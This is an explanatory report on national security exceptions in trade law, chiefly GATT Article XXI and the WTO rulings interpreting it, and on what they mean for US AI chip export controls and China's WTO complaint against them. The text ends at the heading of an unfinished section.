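# National security exceptions in trade law and their effect on AI safety cooperation

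## What do trade rules forbid, and what do their security exceptions allow?

A national security exception is a clause in a trade treaty that lets a state depart from its trade obligations to protect its "essential security interests". The model for most such clauses is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty on trade in goods that 23 governments concluded in 1947. The GATT is now part of the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995. For nearly seventy years, states seldom invoked Article XXI and almost never litigated it. They now invoke it much more freely, and they use it, or could use it, to defend measures that affect artificial intelligence, including export controls on AI chips, rules that keep data inside a country, and subsidies for chip factories.

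Security exceptions in trade law may help entrench AI as a contest between states, and may make it harder for states to negotiate or police a binding agreement on dangerous AI. They could also help such an agreement by giving its members a lawful way to cut off trade with a state that cheats. To judge these possibilities, we first need to know what trade rules forbid, because an exception matters only when a rule would otherwise prohibit what a state wants to do.

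### The duties

After the protectionism of the interwar years, GATT's drafters built the agreement around predictability, as Ahmed explains in *Trade Law and the Coordination of Security-Based Trade Measures* (2026). Its articles range from tariffs and customs procedure to subsidies and state trading. The obligations that matter most for AI are in Articles I, III and XI.

Article I requires members to extend any advantage they give one country's goods "immediately and unconditionally" to like goods from every other member. If Japan charges a 5% tariff on bicycles from Canada, it may not charge 10% on like bicycles from Brazil. Trade lawyers call this most-favoured-nation treatment, although the rule forbids favouritism. As the official edition, GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986), shows, the duty also covers goods "destined for" other countries and the rules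 and formalities of exporting them. The largest exception is for free-trade areas, whose members may treat one another better than outsiders.

Article III applies once foreign goods have cleared customs. A member must treat them no less favourably than like domestic goods in its internal taxes and regulations. A country that charges a 5% sales tax on phones made at home may not charge 10% on similar phones from abroad. The article allows governments to favour domestic suppliers when buying for their own use and to pay subsidies only to domestic producers, though a separate treaty covers subsidies.

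Article XI forbids quotas and outright bans. A member may tax trade, but it may not impose "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges". For example, a country may not cap its copper exports at 100,000 tonnes a year, though Article XI lets it tax them. The article covers restrictions made through quotas, "import or export licences or other measures", and the mention of export licences matters most for AI chips. A member may still restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of food or other essential products. Under Article XIII, a member that restricts exports to one country must also restrict like exports to all other countries.

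### Article XXI, clause by clause

The article is less than a page long. Its opening words, "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", give it precedence over every duty just described, and three lettered paragraphs follow.

Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It does not limit this right to a list of circumstances, and it does not by itself permit any restriction on trade.

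Paragraph (b) does most of the work. A member may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, so long as the action fits one of three descriptions:

- (i) It relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium and plutonium, or to the materials from which they derive.
- (ii) It relates to traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war, or to traffic in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment.
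- (iii) The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) lets a member carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. If the Security Council orders an embargo, members can obey without breaking the GATT.

The fissionable-materials clause in paragraph (b) is narrow and dated, but the other two clauses can be read broadly. An army needs boots, lorries, flour and computers, so nearly anyone who sells these things indirectly supplies a military establishment. Voon's *The Security Exception in WTO Law* describes one government's attempt at a very broad reading. In 1975 Sweden put import quotas on leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots. It told its trading partners that it had acted in the spirit of Article XXI, because it needed to keep enough production at home to meet basic needs in a war. If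 that reasoning covers footwear, it could cover almost any industry. The partners were doubtful, pointing out that Sweden had offered no detailed economic justification and that they had unemployment of their own. Sweden later dropped the quotas on leather and plastic shoes.

A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, quotes one of the lead American negotiators of 1947, who feared both a clause too tight to permit real security measures and one so broad that it would allow "measures which really have a commercial purpose". In the text the drafters agreed on, the balance depends on a few words, above all "which it considers". These words make Article XXI self-judging to some degree, meaning that the state invoking it decides for itself, wholly or in part, whether its conditions are met. WTO members have argued ever since about how much the state may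 decide for itself.

Two other WTO agreements contain near copies of Article XXI. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has one in its Article XIV bis, and TRIPS, which deals with intellectual property, has one in its Article 73. Beyond the WTO, Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020), in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*, searched a database of trade treaties and found a national security exception in 291 regional and preferential agreements. The count is approximate because the database describes "security" as military cooperation, anti-terrorism, peace-building and arms control, which does not quite match a clause that excuses a trade restriction. They write that most of the clauses resemble Article XXI, but that the one in the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea can be read as ruling out review by adjudicators altogether.

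Several WTO agreements on goods, including the one on subsidies, have no security exception of their own. It is undecided whether a state can invoke Article XXI of the GATT to excuse a breach of these agreements.

Article XXI is often confused with Article XX, which sets out the general exceptions. Article XX excuses measures to protect public morals, to protect human, animal or plant life or health, or to conserve exhaustible natural resources, among other aims. Unlike Article XXI, it bars members from applying these measures in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade. A country that bans a toxic toy from one supplier but admits the same toy from another would therefore probably lose a dispute, even though it has a health reason for the ban. Article XX also requires that a health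 measure be "necessary", while Article XXI covers measures the state "considers necessary".

Export controls on strategic technology such as AI deliberately target particular countries. A government might defend such a control under Article XX by arguing that a dangerous AI system threatens human life, but it would then have to explain why it sells to one country and not to another where the risk is the same. Article XXI does not require that explanation, so a government relying on it can openly name its adversary.

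### How a dispute runs, and where it now stops

The WTO does not approve security measures in advance, so the exception comes up in litigation only if another member complains. The Cato Institute paper describes it as an affirmative defence, meaning that once the complaining state alleges a breach, the respondent can invoke the exception but must show that it applies.

A dispute starts with consultations, which are private talks between the two governments. Taubman (2004), in *The Process*, a chapter of the WTO's handbook, counts a mutually agreed solution as one of the two main ways to settle a complaint, and the parties most often find one during these talks. If the talks fail, the complainant asks the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit, to set up a panel. The respondent can block the first request but not the second. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding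 additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) describes a current dispute over American tariffs. The two countries held consultations on 25 September 2026 but did not resolve it. Brazil made its first request for a panel on 24 November, and the United States objected, but Brazil may ask again.

A panel is the group of adjudicators that first hears a case. It normally has three members, or five in exceptional cases, whom the WTO appoints for that dispute alone, according to a University of Oslo guide to key terms. The panel reviews the facts and the law and writes a report, which becomes binding only when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it. Adoption used to be almost automatic, because members could block it only by a consensus that included the winner. Once the report is adopted, the loser must bring its measure into line with the rules. If it doesn't, and the two sides can't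 agree on compensation, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

Article XXIII of the GATT also allows a second kind of complaint, called a non-violation complaint. A member can object to a measure that breaks no rule if the measure takes away a benefit the member could expect from the agreement. The remedy is compensation or some other adjustment, never an order to withdraw the measure. This seems well suited to security disputes, since a panel could grant the complainant a remedy without finding that anyone broke the law, but states have been reluctant to use it. Nine governments challenged the steel and aluminium tariffs that the United States imposed in 2018 on security grounds. Voon notes that four of them raised non-violation claims when they requested consultations but left them out when they requested panels. She adds that it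 is unclear whether a state can bring such a claim once the other side has invoked the security exception.

A party that dislikes a panel report may appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and members cannot adopt the report while the appeal is pending. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. According to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), the United States refused to let the WTO replace members whose terms ended from 2017 onward. By December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear new appeals. That last member, Hong Zhao, gave her farewell remarks on 30 November 2020 (Stewart 2020, *Farewell Remarks of WTO AB Member Prof. Dr. Hong Zhao*).

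Since then, a losing state has been able to block a panel report by appealing it. No one is there to hear the appeal, so the report is never adopted. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled against certain American tax credits that reward domestic content, and the United States promptly appealed. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) discusses this appeal against the background of stalled talks on WTO reform. Indonesia also appealed after it lost a case over its limits on nickel ore exports, and the EU (2026), which had brought that case, complained that the appeal blocked any final and binding resolution. Wikipedia's article *Appellate Body* says that 32 panel rulings had been appealed into the void by April 2025, a count it attributes to the WTO.

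The Appellate Body seems unlikely to be restored soon. At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the body's vacancies, and the United States declined, as it had every time before. The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that no government had agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples. Members have held an information session on making panel reports final without appeal, but Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which tracks the reform talks, found in September 2026 that nobody had reported progress on any part of dispute-settlement reform since December 2024.

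In April 2020, nineteen members announced a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), whose participants agree to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* counts twenty-six participants at the end of 2023, including the EU and China but not the United States. A dispute between China and the EU can therefore still end in a binding ruling, but one between China and the United States, where most of the quarrel over AI chips lies, can do so only if the loser chooses not to appeal.

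### One machine tool, two customers

Suppose countries A, B and C all belong to the WTO. A makes a machine tool that cuts metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and its government requires a licence for every export. It grants licences routinely for exports to B and refuses them for exports to C.

The refusal breaches Article XI because refusing a licence amounts to banning the export. It also breaches Article I, since tools bound for B receive an advantage that like tools bound for C do not, and Article XIII, since A restricts exports to C without similarly restricting exports to all other countries. Article III doesn't apply because it protects foreign goods inside A's market, and this tool is being exported. If A refused licences to every country, it would no longer discriminate, but it would still breach Article XI.

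C asks for consultations, which fail, and gets a panel at its second request. A needs the exception only at this point, and it has to find a part of paragraph (b) that fits. If the tool shapes parts for uranium centrifuges, A might try (i). If C's buyers make missile casings, A can invoke (ii), and the word "indirectly" helps it if the buyer is a civilian firm that resells to the army. If A and C are at war or close to it, A can invoke (iii). If the panel asks how A knows who the buyers are, A can cite paragraph (a) and refuse to reveal its intelligence, but the evidence it withholds may be what would prove its defence.

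If the panel accepts the defence, A keeps its licensing policy and the tool doesn't ship. If the panel rejects it, the result is the same, assuming A and C have not both joined the MPIA, because A appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. But A will have lost the argument in a public document that C and others will quote for years.

### The same example with chips

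The example describes a real dispute if the machine tool is an AI chip. An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, because AI models need vast numbers of them. Compute is the processing power that such chips supply. Developers use it to train a model, which means adjusting the model until it performs well, and then to run the finished model for users. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Because weights are a file rather than a physical object like a chip, a treaty about goods covers them less clearly.

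An export control, such as A's licensing scheme, is a rule that requires a government licence before a good, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. An AI safety agreement would be a binding agreement between states that limits or sets conditions on the development or use of dangerous AI systems, for instance by capping the compute used for a single model. Verification is how the parties to such an agreement check that the others comply, whether by sending inspectors into data centres or by tracking where the chips go.

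## Who decides whether a security claim is valid?

Article XXI(b) of the GATT protects any action "which it considers necessary" for a member's essential security interests, provided the action relates to nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken during war or another emergency. Governments disagree about whether "which it considers" applies only to the necessity of the action or also to these conditions.

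On the broad reading, the phrase applies to everything, so the state decides what it must do, which of its interests are essential, and whether there is an emergency at all. Once it invokes the exception, a panel has nothing left to examine. The United States holds this view. According to the US Trade Representative's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), which condenses its pleadings in a dispute over steel, governments that joined the WTO kept the right to protect their security as they see fit and never agreed to let adjudicators review how they use it.

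On the narrow reading, "considers" applies only to "necessary". A state may judge for itself what its security requires, but whether a war or an emergency exists is a question of fact that a panel can check.

The grammar allows both readings. The clause that opens with "which it considers" continues into the three descriptions, which supports the United States' reading. But if the state alone decides whether a description fits, the list excludes nothing, and the drafters could have ended the sentence at "essential security interests". Both sides have therefore searched the archives for evidence of what the drafters intended.

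### The drafting and the early cases

The GATT grew out of talks on a broader charter for an International Trade Organization, which was never established. A draft of the charter written in New York in early 1947 listed security measures alongside health and conservation measures. The text appears in the IELP Blog post *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018). The list began with a ban on arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade, so a state acting for its security would have had to respect that ban too.

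Later that year, in Geneva, the negotiators moved the security exceptions into a separate article without the ban and added the words "which it considers". According to an American document of 15 September 1947, quoted in IELP Blog's *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018), the change was a response to the Senate Finance Committee, and the new wording was meant to make clear that members could apply the exceptions "as they themselves determine".

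This is good evidence for the broad reading, but it records what one delegation told a committee whose support it needed, and 22 other governments also agreed to the text. In Geneva the same delegation had warned against a clause loose enough to shelter commercial measures, which would be an odd concern if nobody could review the clause's use. Pinchis-Paulsen's archival history, *The Making of the GATT Security Exception*, ends with a "bifurcated" approach to interpretation, in which the invoking state judges some elements of the clause and others stay open to review.

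The first test came in the late 1940s, when the United States required licences for many exports to Europe. According to the WTO's *Article XXI*, a database entry on the dispute, an American official told Congress in January 1949 that the government licensed shipments to Western Europe "fairly freely" and restricted those to Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia, by then under communist rule, complained that this broke the duty to treat all members alike.

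The member governments debated the complaint in Annecy on 8 June 1949, as recorded in the GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949). The Czechoslovak delegate, Augenthaler, said that the Americans had stretched the term "war material" so far that "no one knew what it really covered". He also warned that any government could use the same excuse to restrict imports, by saying that relying on foreign suppliers weakened its security. The American delegate, Evans, replied that the controls covered only 200 of some 3,000 groups of goods and that exporters could appeal refusals to a board. The British delegate thought every country "must have the last resort on questions relating to its own security". Czechoslovakia lost by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

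The vote supports the American reading less than it might seem to. Britain took something like the broad view, but Pakistan and the United States argued the merits. Pakistan's delegate explained that he voted against the charge because nobody had proved it, and the United States itself asked the meeting to dismiss the complaint as "not supported by facts". The chairman asked the governments to vote on whether the United States had broken its obligations, and they would have had no reason to do so if they had thought they couldn't review a security measure. The one-sentence decision gives no reasons, and Augenthaler said that his government did not accept it as legally valid.

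For decades afterwards, governments asserted the broad reading when it suited them, and no adjudicator tested it. When Ghana boycotted Portuguese goods in 1961, it said each member was the sole judge of its own security needs. The European Community argued similarly in 1982, when it stopped imports from Argentina during the Falklands war. Trading partners questioned Sweden's 1975 footwear quotas but filed no formal complaint, so there was no ruling on them either. In 1985 Nicaragua obtained a panel against an American embargo, but the panel's terms barred it from examining whether the security claim was valid. The panel asked in its report how members could stop abuse of the exception if each state alone decided when it applied. The members never adopted the report.

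*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law review article, reviews most of these episodes and finds that they do not support an entirely self-judging clause. That seems right, but they give little support to the opposite view either, since they mostly show governments avoiding the question.

### Four rulings

From 1 January 2016, Russia barred Ukrainian lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan from crossing the shared border. They had to go through Belarus instead, and some goods could not cross Russia at all. Ukraine complained that this broke the GATT's guarantee of freedom of transit. According to the WTO's edited panel report, *Russia* (2019), Russia invoked the emergency clause, Article XXI(b)(iii), and asked the panel to record that it had done so and go no further.

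The panel refused, and became the first at the WTO to interpret the article. It read the three descriptions as objective limits. It held that an emergency in international relations means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count.

The panel gave the state much more discretion over the rest. Essential security interests are those related to the core functions of a state, which are protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Each state may define its own interests, but it must do so in good faith and say enough about them to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from open war, the more the state has to explain. The measure need only be a plausible way to protect the interest.

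Russia passed this test easily. It had said little about the emergency beyond pointing to publicly known events of 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, but the United Nations General Assembly had recognised the conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions over it. The case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* points out that respondents rarely win WTO disputes so completely. Neither side appealed, and the WTO adopted the report on 26 April 2019.

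The plausibility check may be too easy to pass. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic critique of the ruling, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the transit limits and questions whether Russia applied them in good faith. The timing fits that suspicion, because a trade pact between Ukraine and the EU that Russia had opposed took effect the day the limits began. But a commercial motive would not rule out a security motive, and the panel did not ask which was stronger.

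**Saudi Arabia and Qatar (2020).** In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing Saudi viewers the channels of beIN, a Qatari sports network. Qatar complained under TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It said Saudi rules kept beIN from hiring a Saudi lawyer to sue, and the Saudi authorities would not prosecute the pirates. In its defense, Saudi Arabia relied on the security exception in TRIPS, which is nearly identical to Article XXI.

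The panel adopted the Russia test and agreed that a complete break in relations was an emergency. It found that keeping beIN away from Saudi lawyers was a plausible part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris, but that refusing to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ was not, because Saudi Arabia could have done so without dealing with any Qataris. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which was no longer functioning. The two countries later reconciled and ended the dispute in 2022 without adopting the report. The refusal to prosecute remains the only measure that a panel has found too remote from the security interest behind it.

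**Steel and aluminium (2022).** In March 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries its defence relied on. Augenthaler had warned about this use of import restrictions in 1949. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case, and the panels ruled on all four on 9 December 2022. They held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that the worldwide glut of steel and aluminium behind the tariffs was not. Alexander (2023), in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, writes that the rulings served to "quash the idea" that a member can invoke the exception whenever it likes. The rulings carry less force because they never took effect. The United States appealed them in January 2023 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear cases.

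**Hong Kong's labels (2022).** After China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods from the territory to be labelled "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The panel took the American concerns about human rights seriously, but it defined an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. It found no emergency, noting that the United States still cooperated with both Hong Kong and China in many areas. The United States appealed this ruling too, to an Appellate Body that had no members to hear the case.

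### The test that results

Taken together, the rulings require a state to show three things when it relies on the emergency clause:

1. An essential security interest exists, and the state has described it well enough for a panel to see that the claim is sincere.
2. The measure has a plausible link to that interest.
3. A war or other emergency existed when the state acted. The panel decides this for itself.

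The panels first considered whether there was an emergency, and in the two American disputes they went no further. Only the panels in the Russian and Saudi disputes applied the tests of sincerity and plausibility. No panel has yet ruled on the clauses about nuclear materials and military supplies, although the reasoning in the Russian dispute suggests that the panel would have checked those conditions too.

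The panels also disagreed about how serious an emergency must be. The 2019 definition includes "heightened tension", which is common in modern diplomacy. The 2022 definitions require something close to war or a rupture in relations. The French text of the GATT, which is as authoritative as the English, uses the phrase *grave tension internationale*, which seems to fall between the two.

Only the Russian report is binding, and it binds only Russia and Ukraine. WTO panels do not have to follow earlier panels, but they usually do when they find the reasoning persuasive. A future respondent should therefore expect some version of this test, though the threshold is uncertain.

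A high threshold meant to restrain security measures could also encourage more drastic ones. IELP Blog's *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) argues that governments might adopt harsher policies, such as ending economic relations altogether, to prove that friendly relations no longer exist. Saudi Arabia, which cut every tie, easily established an emergency, while the United States, which kept trading and talking with China, failed to establish one.

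### The American case against review

The United States concluded from the 2022 rulings that panels should not rule on national security at all. At a WTO meeting in January 2023, it said it was "a mistake to begin adjudicating national security at the WTO". María Pagán, then the US ambassador to the WTO, objected that the rulings would let a state protect itself only "after irreparable damage is done", according to *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

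Pagán's objection has force because much security policy aims to prevent an emergency, and a government that must wait for one has waited too long. It applies directly to China's complaint about American controls on AI chips, because those controls are meant to limit what an army can do in future. The clause on military supplies partly addresses the objection, since it doesn't require an emergency. A state can use it in peacetime if it can show that the goods go, even indirectly, to a military establishment. That still leaves out threats that involve neither military supplies nor a present crisis, and some of these may be serious.

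Other WTO members had compared the self-judging exception with countries' practice of declaring themselves "developing" to get easier terms, which the United States opposes. In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, the United States replied that development is measurable, while what a state's security interests are, whether they are essential, and what it considers necessary to protect them are "subjective assessments". This distinction is reasonable, but it supports the narrow reading, because whether two countries are at war, or whether a firm sells to an army, is much more like a country's income than like a subjective assessment.

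The United States made its full proposal in March 2026, shortly before a conference of trade ministers in Yaoundé, Cameroon. In paper WT/GC/W/998, it asked members to adopt an "authoritative interpretation" of Article XXI and its copies in the agreements on services and intellectual property. Each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. If a member invoked the exception, the panel would "limit its report" to noting that fact. Russia had asked for much the same in 2019.

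The United States gives several reasons, and they are not equally good.

The United States claims to have believed for more than 70 years that each government can judge its own security claims, and says that many others have shared this view. The 1947 document and the statements by Britain, Ghana and the European Community partly support this. But in 1949 the United States also defended its licences on the facts, and governments that invoked sovereignty to defend their own measures may not have meant it as a general rule.

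It also points out that many bilateral and regional agreements let governments judge their own security claims, some of them explicitly. Under a footnote to the American free trade agreement with South Korea, a tribunal must find that the exception applies once a party has invoked it. Negotiators can write such a rule when they want one, so its absence from Article XXI suggests that the drafters of 1947 did not agree on it. The United States can reply that the footnote opens with "for greater certainty" and so only spells out what such clauses always meant.

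The United States' third reason is that security cases drag a trade organisation into politics. This is a fair point that its critics tend to overlook. A panel of three trade specialists is poorly placed to judge whether a government's relations with China are bad enough to justify a security claim, and the 2022 rulings did harden American opposition to the WTO's courts. Yet if no one can review security claims, a government can present any tariff as a security measure, and the members would then fight over those tariffs instead.

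The boldest claim is that litigation is "futile", because no ruling will change a government's mind about a measure it regards as essential. So far the record fits this claim. Russia won its case, so it had nothing to change. Saudi Arabia settled as part of a wider reconciliation, and it is unclear whether the ruling played any part. The United States kept both of its measures after losing, and in 2025 it raised the steel tariff to 50%.

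But this is a very small sample, and half of it comes from the United States. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, so the rulings never took effect and the winners could not ask to retaliate. WTO rulings often have little effect without the threat of retaliation. In 2003, when European retaliation was ready, the United States dropped an earlier set of steel tariffs within weeks of losing an appeal, though it had not defended those tariffs on security grounds.

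States also refuse to comply with rulings that have nothing to do with security. The EU lost a case over hormone-treated beef in 1998 and kept its ban. The United States then placed duties on European goods worth about $117 million a year, the amount WTO arbitrators had set. The litigation was still useful to the United States, which got something for its losses. So even if a state won't withdraw a security measure, that is mainly a reason to change the remedy.

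### Letting the state act, and making it pay

The United States had already proposed the same authoritative interpretation, together with a form of compensation, in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reproduces the terms. The complaining state would agree not to challenge the security claim and would instead bring a non-violation complaint, which alleges a lost benefit without alleging a breach. The state that imposed the measure would agree not to contest that complaint, provided that the complainant had not already retaliated. An arbitrator would then calculate the trade lost because of the measure, and the complainant could withdraw tariff concessions of equal value.

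Trade lawyers use the term "rebalancing" for letting a country harmed by a security measure restrict an equivalent amount of trade in return. If an arbitrator confirms that an importing country's security tariff costs an exporting country $300 million a year in sales, the exporting country may raise its own tariffs enough to reduce trade in the other direction by the same amount. Nobody has to decide whether the threat was real. The importing country can keep its tariff, but the prospect of retaliation gives governments a reason not to label commercial measures as security measures. An arbitrator's award does not go to the Appellate Body, so the loser cannot block it with an appeal that will go unheard.

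Several commentators had wanted something like this. After the 2022 rulings, *Straight to Rebalancing?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discussed non-violation complaints as a route for security disputes. The IELP Blog post had argued for immediate rebalancing but cautioned that non-violation complaints are hard to win and that the remedy is weaker than for an ordinary breach. The American terms address both concerns, because the respondent concedes the complaint in advance and the complainant can retaliate.

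States cannot simply start rebalancing on their own. When the US steel tariffs began in 2018, China, the EU and others immediately imposed counter-tariffs, arguing that the American measures were really safeguards, temporary protections that trading partners may offset. In 2023 a panel rejected this argument in China's case. China then blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer has the members to hear cases. The United States had blocked a ruling in China's favor the same way a few months earlier. Prompt rebalancing therefore needs a new agreement among WTO members.

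It also has weaknesses as policy. A small country that raises its tariffs on American goods mostly hurts itself, so the right to retaliate helps Lesotho much less than the EU. The method also suits tariffs better than export controls. An arbitrator can count lost sales, but in the previous section's example, country C lost everything it would have made with a machine tool it could not buy. That loss is far harder to measure, and higher tariffs on A's goods would not get C the tool.

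The March 2026 proposal includes the bar on review but does not mention compensation. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the Trump administration still regards a non-violation complaint as the proper remedy. The answer matters because the 2024 proposal offered other members that remedy in exchange for giving up review, and without it they would get nothing in return.

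Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, argue instead for closer review. Panels have concentrated on when a state may use the exception, and the three want panels to examine how the state uses it too. They start from the premise that "national security" has no fixed content. A threat from St Kitts and Nevis might worry Grenada but not the United States. The same measure can protect a country from an enemy or a local industry from competition, so a panel that treats security as a single idea will sometimes excuse protectionism and sometimes condemn real security measures.

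A review of this kind would suit the steel case. A panel could have asked why a tariff meant to keep American mills ready for war also applied to steel from military allies, without first deciding whether a steel glut was an emergency. The treaty's text makes such a review difficult. "Considers necessary" seems to leave the choice of means to the state, and the drafters dropped the ban on arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection from the security exception when they moved from New York to Geneva. Panels could conduct part of this review under the duty of good faith, which the Russian panel already used, but they would probably need new treaty language to go much further.

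### Where the other members stand

The American interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members, or 125 of 166, so 42 members could block it. Members have never used this procedure. The African Group, which has more than forty members, wants tighter control of security claims. In *MC14 in Yaoundé*, Naidu (2026) compares the reform papers that governments submitted before the conference and groups China with the African Group on this point. The African Group is concerned that the growing use of security measures favours large economies and allows arbitrary protectionism. China wrote in its own paper, which Third World Network reported in February 2026, that "abuse of security exceptions" is eroding the trading system and bringing back trade relations based on power.

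In 1949 Britain wanted every country to have the final say on its own security, but it now asks only for a way forward that satisfies all members. The *EU Submission on WTO Reform* (2026) favours a system flexible enough for different "security preferences", as long as it is backed by working dispute settlement. That wording leaves room for a bargain on rebalancing, though the EU has not offered one. The EU also wants to link talks on dispute settlement to progress on other WTO reforms, which makes an early deal on security less likely.

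The ministers met in Yaoundé from 26 to 30 March 2026 and spent a day on reform, with "no meaningful outcome", according to Trade β Blog. In June the WTO appointed ambassadors to lead talks under four headings: decision-making, foundational issues such as non-discrimination, development, and fair competition. Security does not have its own heading. In their first reports, in August, the ambassadors wrote that members were "not engaged in a negotiation, but in a discussion", according to Kanth's report *WTO* (2026) for Third World Network.

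More papers appeared in the autumn, but there was little progress. The WTO's (2026) summary of the 23 October session lists plurilateral deals, excess capacity and late notifications among the subjects, but not the security exception. Dispute settlement is being discussed in separate talks, where members agreed in September that they first needed to relearn how the system had worked. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) describes the wider reform effort as keeping the discussion alive until the politics changes. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

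## Would chip export controls survive a legal challenge?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. China complained to the WTO two months later. No panel has heard the complaint, so we have to judge whether the controls are lawful from the treaty's text and the rulings on other measures.

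### What the United States restricts

BIS controls chips mainly by performance. Its usual measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections but the same processing power. BIS dropped the connection test a year later, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the new limits.

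Other controls depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and people that the United States considers a security concern. Exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods, and BIS usually refuses it. A separate list covers military buyers in China, Russia and Venezuela.

The controls also bind companies outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can require an American licence if its maker used American technology or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. If the factory uses American machines, as nearly all advanced chip factories do, it may need an American licence to deliver the chip, even though the chip never enters the United States.

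Chip sales to China have since stopped and started several times. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025, Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. He met Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, and in December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, and that the government would take 25%.

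The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The bureau now reviews licence applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. Stronger chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, still face a presumption of refusal.

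Companies asked to export 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 879,000, according to licensing records that a US House committee released in November (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Far fewer seem to have arrived, partly because the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports around 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. In mid-November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or for how long.

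Meanwhile, the United States was tightening other parts of the system. It restricted Chinese companies' use of chips they rent abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

### China's complaint

In WTO dispute DS615, China accused the United States of restricting civilian goods to weaken other countries' science and "preserve its technology edge". It also said that the foreign direct product rule forces other WTO members to follow American policy. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) sets out the filings and analyses them in detail.

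China mainly claims that the controls violate Article I of the GATT by discriminating and Article XI by restricting exports. It also complained about how the United States had published and administered the rules, and about their effects on investment, patents and services. China revised the complaint in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and again in January 2025, after BIS had announced another round of controls. In the January 2025 addition, China contrasted the refusals it faces with the "presumption of approval" that BIS applies to some other countries.

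The United States agreed to consultations in January 2023 but called national security issues "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO's adjudicators. Taiwan and Russia asked to join the talks. The United States accepted Taiwan, citing its large share of the semiconductor market, and rejected Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. The dispute has not moved past consultations.

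### Do the controls break the basic rules?

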